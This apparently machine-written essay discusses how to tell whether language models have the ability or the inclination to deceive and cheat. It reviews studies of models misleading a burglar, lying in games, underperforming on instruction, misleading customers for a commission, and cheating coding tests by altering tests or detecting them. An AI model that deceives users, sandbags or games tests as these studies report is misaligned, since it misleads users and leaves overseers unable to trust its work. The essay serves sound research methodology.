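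Some developers use broader measures. According to *Instruction Capacity*, OpenAI publishes the share of a model's answers that comply with the company's specification of how models should behave. The share was 72% for GPT-4o and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

Other instructions limit what an agent may do, and these can matter far more than the format of an answer. A model could score perfectly on word limits and bullet points and still do things it had no permission to do. Testers would have to check both what the model did and what it understood its limits to be to tell whether it misunderstood them or knowingly exceeded them.

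## Single cases in which requested behaviour was read as a new ability

A test can show that a model is able to break a rule without showing that it is inclined to. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. A model that does something well on request has the ability, but this doesn't show whether it would do the same thing unasked. Most of the cases in this section involve the last of the three ways to mistake instruction following for a new ability, in which the prompt asked for the behaviour.

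Suppose two models write advertisements for used cars, and a researcher counts how often they leave out a known fault. The numbers are made up:

| | Told to leave out faults | Not told to |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 2% |
| Second model | 60% | 55% |

Both models can write a misleading advertisement, and the first test alone would show no difference between them. The first model rarely writes one unless the seller asks, while the second does so about as often whether or not the seller asks. If each figure comes from 100 advertisements, the second model's gap between 60% and 55% could be due to chance, so the instruction may have no effect on that model.

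The 2% isn't nothing, either. It could be carelessness or a weak inclination, and in a million advertisements it would mean 20,000 missing faults.

Models' inclinations can also affect their ordinary test scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four inclinations, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions on subjects they know little about. Differences in these inclinations caused models with similar abilities to perform differently on tasks, in predictable ways.

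### Misleading a burglar

The best-known case is *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023), which gave ten models short stories that ended in a choice between two actions. In one story, the model is in a house with a burglar who wants to steal an expensive item, and the prompt adds "You want to avoid this." The burglar asks where the item is, and the model has to point out one of two rooms. In another, the model has to put a label naming the expensive item on one of two boxes before the burglar arrives. Each model got 240 versions of each story.

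GPT-4 misled the burglar 98.3% of the time in the first story and 100% in the second. ChatGPT did so 89.6% and 97.9% of the time. An older GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, averaged 62.7%, and GPT-2 XL averaged 49.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Hagendorff concluded that the ability to deceive had emerged in the newest models.

That is reasonable evidence of ability in simple cases, but the prompt gave the models their goal. Hagendorff acknowledges this, explaining that he added such phrases to "provoke" goal-directed behaviour. Misleading the burglar is also what most decent people would do. A model can get a perfect score without any inclination to deceive if it follows the goal in the story and correctly predicts that the burglar will believe the answer.

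The ability was also narrow, as a harder version of the task showed. In this version, someone has warned the burglar to expect a trick, so the way to mislead him is to point to the room that really does contain the expensive item. ChatGPT did this only 5.8% of the time, and 3.3% with the labels. A model that always directed the burglar to the cheap object would score 100% on the easy stories and 0% on the hard ones, and ChatGPT came close to that. When Hagendorff asked where a person with such a warning would look, ChatGPT was right 85.8% and 93.8% of the time, so it could answer the question about beliefs but didn't use the answer when choosing what to do.

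#### The same stories without the goal

Hagendorff then replaced the burglar with an ordinary person who only wants to look at the item, and deleted the sentence that gave the model a goal. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models chose the misleading option.

| Task | ChatGPT, with goal | ChatGPT, without | GPT-4, with goal | GPT-4, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point out a room | 89.6 | 9.2 | 98.3 | 0.4 |
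| Label a box | 97.9 | 35.8 | 100 | 22.9 |

GPT-4's 0.4% is one case in 240. On this task, GPT-4 looks like the first model in the made-up example, which can mislead on request but hardly ever does so otherwise.

Hagendorff interprets the remaining deception as a sign of slight misalignment, but it may just be error, since he also reports that the models sometimes lost track of which object was where. He could have checked by asking the same models which box held the expensive item.

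The comparison also changed both the presence of a burglar and the stated goal at once. GPT-4 might have misled a burglar without being given a goal, and a story with a burglar but no stated goal would have tested that.

A further experiment added a preface with instructions to imagine being among rivals and to consider unethical strategies. GPT-4's rates rose to 59.6% for the rooms and 90.8% for the labels. ChatGPT's rose to 53.3% and 49.2%, but random choice would give about the same rates, so the preface may only have confused the model.

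Hagendorff acknowledges that his study can't show how inclined models are to deceive in general. It is easy to overlook this limit when citing the result. Berti and colleagues fairly cite the study among work on harmful capabilities. But they also write that AI systems "develop harmful behaviors, including deception" as their reasoning improves, a claim that needs evidence about what models do unasked. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, compares a model asked to deceive to a person reading out a misleading script. The listener may well be deceived, but the scriptwriter planned the deception.

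The reason the newer models did better is also unclear. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) lists model size, memorization from larger datasets and newer training methods as possible causes. Better instruction following could explain part of the improvement if the older models ignored the sentence that gave them a goal. It probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because some older models also did badly on the plain questions about beliefs, which set no goal. FLAN-T5 got 46.5% of those right and BLOOM 54.8%.

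A requested failure can also be mistaken for a missing ability. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play children aged one to six. The models answered more questions about false beliefs correctly when they played older children. Someone who saw only GPT-4's answers as a one-year-old could conclude that it didn't understand false beliefs.

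### Lessons from ape language

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers reported that apes had learned sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to show this with a chimpanzee called Nim, but when he reviewed the recordings, he found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realizing it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers risk the same error when they study AI scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want.

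Summerfield and colleagues' simplest example is research on models that deliberately underperform. In one study, as they describe it, researchers told a model to answer certain questions wrongly, and it gave more wrong answers than when told to answer correctly. Summerfield and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out a more ordinary explanation, that "AI models tend to follow user instructions where possible".

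Most of the studies that Summerfield and colleagues criticize are less direct. The prompt gives the model a role, a goal and strong pressure, in a story where an unethical act would achieve the goal. Other prompts contain two conflicting instructions, as in some reports of models resisting shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying the same conflict in a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another was better, might waver between them without alarming anyone.

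They criticize the evidence but don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They also stress that nobody knows whether ability and inclination grow together as models get larger, so researchers have to test each separately.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that the ability by itself creates some risk, but they consider it a lesser one because, if models are fully compliant, "you can tell them what to do". This is only partly reassuring, since the person giving the instructions may be a fraudster and benchmarks show that current models are far from fully compliant.

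They also answer the objection that scheming can be part of following instructions. They think this would be much less worrying than a model that forms harmful goals by itself. That seems right, but a prompt can supply a goal without saying how to reach it. Hagendorff's prompts never told GPT-4 to lie, although they offered lying as one of two options. If a model regularly chooses deception as a means to ordinary goals, its users will get deception they didn't ask for.

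### Deception and cheating that nobody requested

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested whether models deceive without being asked to. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. Eighteen models played a game in which two players each choose A or B and earn points that depend on both choices. The model chose first and then sent the other player a message about its choice. The prompt described the points and didn't mention lying. They counted it as a misrepresentation if a model chose A but claimed to have chosen B.

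Every model did this in at least some conditions. By itself, that proves little, because a model that picked both its choice and its message at random would contradict itself half the time. The changes between conditions are more informative:

- Eleven of the 18 models misrepresented their choice more often in a competitive game than in one where nobody could earn any points.
- Eleven did so more often when the message arrived before the other player's choice, and so could influence it, than when it arrived afterwards.

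Random answers wouldn't produce that pattern. The evidence for an effect of the rewards is weaker than the evidence for an effect of the timing, since only four models still showed the reward effect after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Taylor and Bergen then added the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" to the prompt. This significantly reduced misrepresentation in eight models and ended it in GPT-4 Turbo, but it remained fairly frequent in Llama 3 70B. So some deception persists under a neutral prompt, and even under one that discourages it.

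A prompt that offers points still gives the model something to pursue. Taylor and Bergen accept this: they define deception as misleading output that helps carry out the prompt's instructions, and they don't claim that the models were pursuing goals of their own. A reminder about morality is also weaker than a ban.

#### Programs that can't honestly pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a test in which cheating is actually banned. They altered the automatic tests for coding tasks to contradict the written specification. In one version, two tests require different results for the same input. An honest program can't pass both, so any model that passes must have cheated, for example by changing the tests or writing code that recognizes them.

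The experiment compared four prompts on one set of tasks. All four prompts forbade changing the tests. The loosest asked the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The next left out the request to pass the tests. The strictest told the model to stop and explain if the tests were faulty, and not to shape its code to get past them.

The choice of prompt made no significant difference to the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks. On the impossible ones, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time with either of the two loosest prompts. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. A researcher who had used only one of these prompts could have reported that GPT-5 nearly always cheats or almost never does, depending on the prompt.

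On harder tasks from real software projects, the ban was much less effective. GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with a looser prompt and 54% with a strict one. The rates for Claude Opus 4.1 were 55% and 50%. These results are the best evidence in these papers for the reply to Summerfield and colleagues, because obedience to the written prompt can't explain behaviour that the prompt prohibits.

This result still doesn't show that the models wanted to cheat. They got repeated attempts, with feedback whenever they failed the tests, and that could easily work as a request to pass them. When Zhong and colleagues let the models end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, while Opus 4.1's changed much less. Much of GPT-5's cheating, at least, seems to have depended on having no accepted way to give up.

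### Removing, reversing and rewording the request

These cases suggest some checks that any researcher can run before describing a behaviour as a model's own.

The simplest check is still to remove the instruction, though requests can remain in a default system message, in the role the model plays or in feedback about failed tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, deleting the words "pass all tests" left the rate of cheating above 85%, but the tests themselves were still there. The check can also miss rare behaviour. A model that misled no one in 240 trials could still mislead people about 1% of the time.

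A researcher can also forbid the behaviour. If it continues, the model isn't just doing what the prompt says. But the model may be bad at following that kind of instruction, like the small models that kept answering ordinary questions correctly when told to answer wrongly. If the behaviour stops, the model may only be obeying the ban, so the result doesn't show what it does by default.

#### Reversing the question

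*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) used another version of this check, which reverses the question, to look for deception in 16 models when the prompts gave no reason to deceive. Each prompt lists which people can contact each other and asks whether one person can reach another through the chain. The researchers looked for models that were better at recognizing complete chains than at noticing a missing link.

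A model that simply likes to answer "yes" would show the same difference. So Wu and colleagues also asked each question in a reversed form, in which the correct answer to a complete chain is "no". They then calculated

score = log √(R₁ · R₂)

where R₁ is the accuracy on complete chains divided by the accuracy on broken ones, and R₂ is the same ratio for the reversed questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of the complete chains and 60% of the broken ones right, so that R₁ is 1.5. If it only prefers the word "yes", the accuracies swap when the questions are reversed, R₂ is 0.67 and the score is about zero. If it really tends to treat chains as complete, R₂ is also 1.5 and the score stays well above zero.

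This removes one innocent explanation but leaves another. Wu and colleagues regard a high score as strong evidence of deception if the model also tends to fail the hard question and then answer an easier, related one correctly. But a model that finds long chains difficult and assumes they are complete would produce both results without deceiving anyone. For most models, both measures rose as the questions got harder, as we would expect from a lack of skill.

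#### Rewording and comparing rates

Rewording the prompt shows whether a result depends on one choice of words. For instance, Wu and colleagues had a language model rephrase each of their questions. But if every version keeps the same burglar, goal and two options, they all contain the same hint, however many there are. Rewording is a better test when it also changes the story, as in the dessert example.

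Each of these checks requires comparing the right rates. In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, a small study of four models, Pham (2025) had a model recommend restaurants to a customer while earning a commission from the one the customer wouldn't like. In some conditions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 misled the customer in no more than half of the rounds when nobody told them to, but succeeded at least 95% of the time when they tried. The first rate reflects inclination and the second ability, although success also depended on the customer, another language model.

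In Pham's other game, all four models chose to deceive every time, even without being instructed to. The prompt cast the model as a misaligned system facing a safety evaluation and attached payoffs to the outcome. A rate of 100% in that role is a poor guide to what the same model would do as an ordinary assistant. Comparing it with the rate under an explicit instruction wouldn't reveal this problem, because the role is the same in both conditions.
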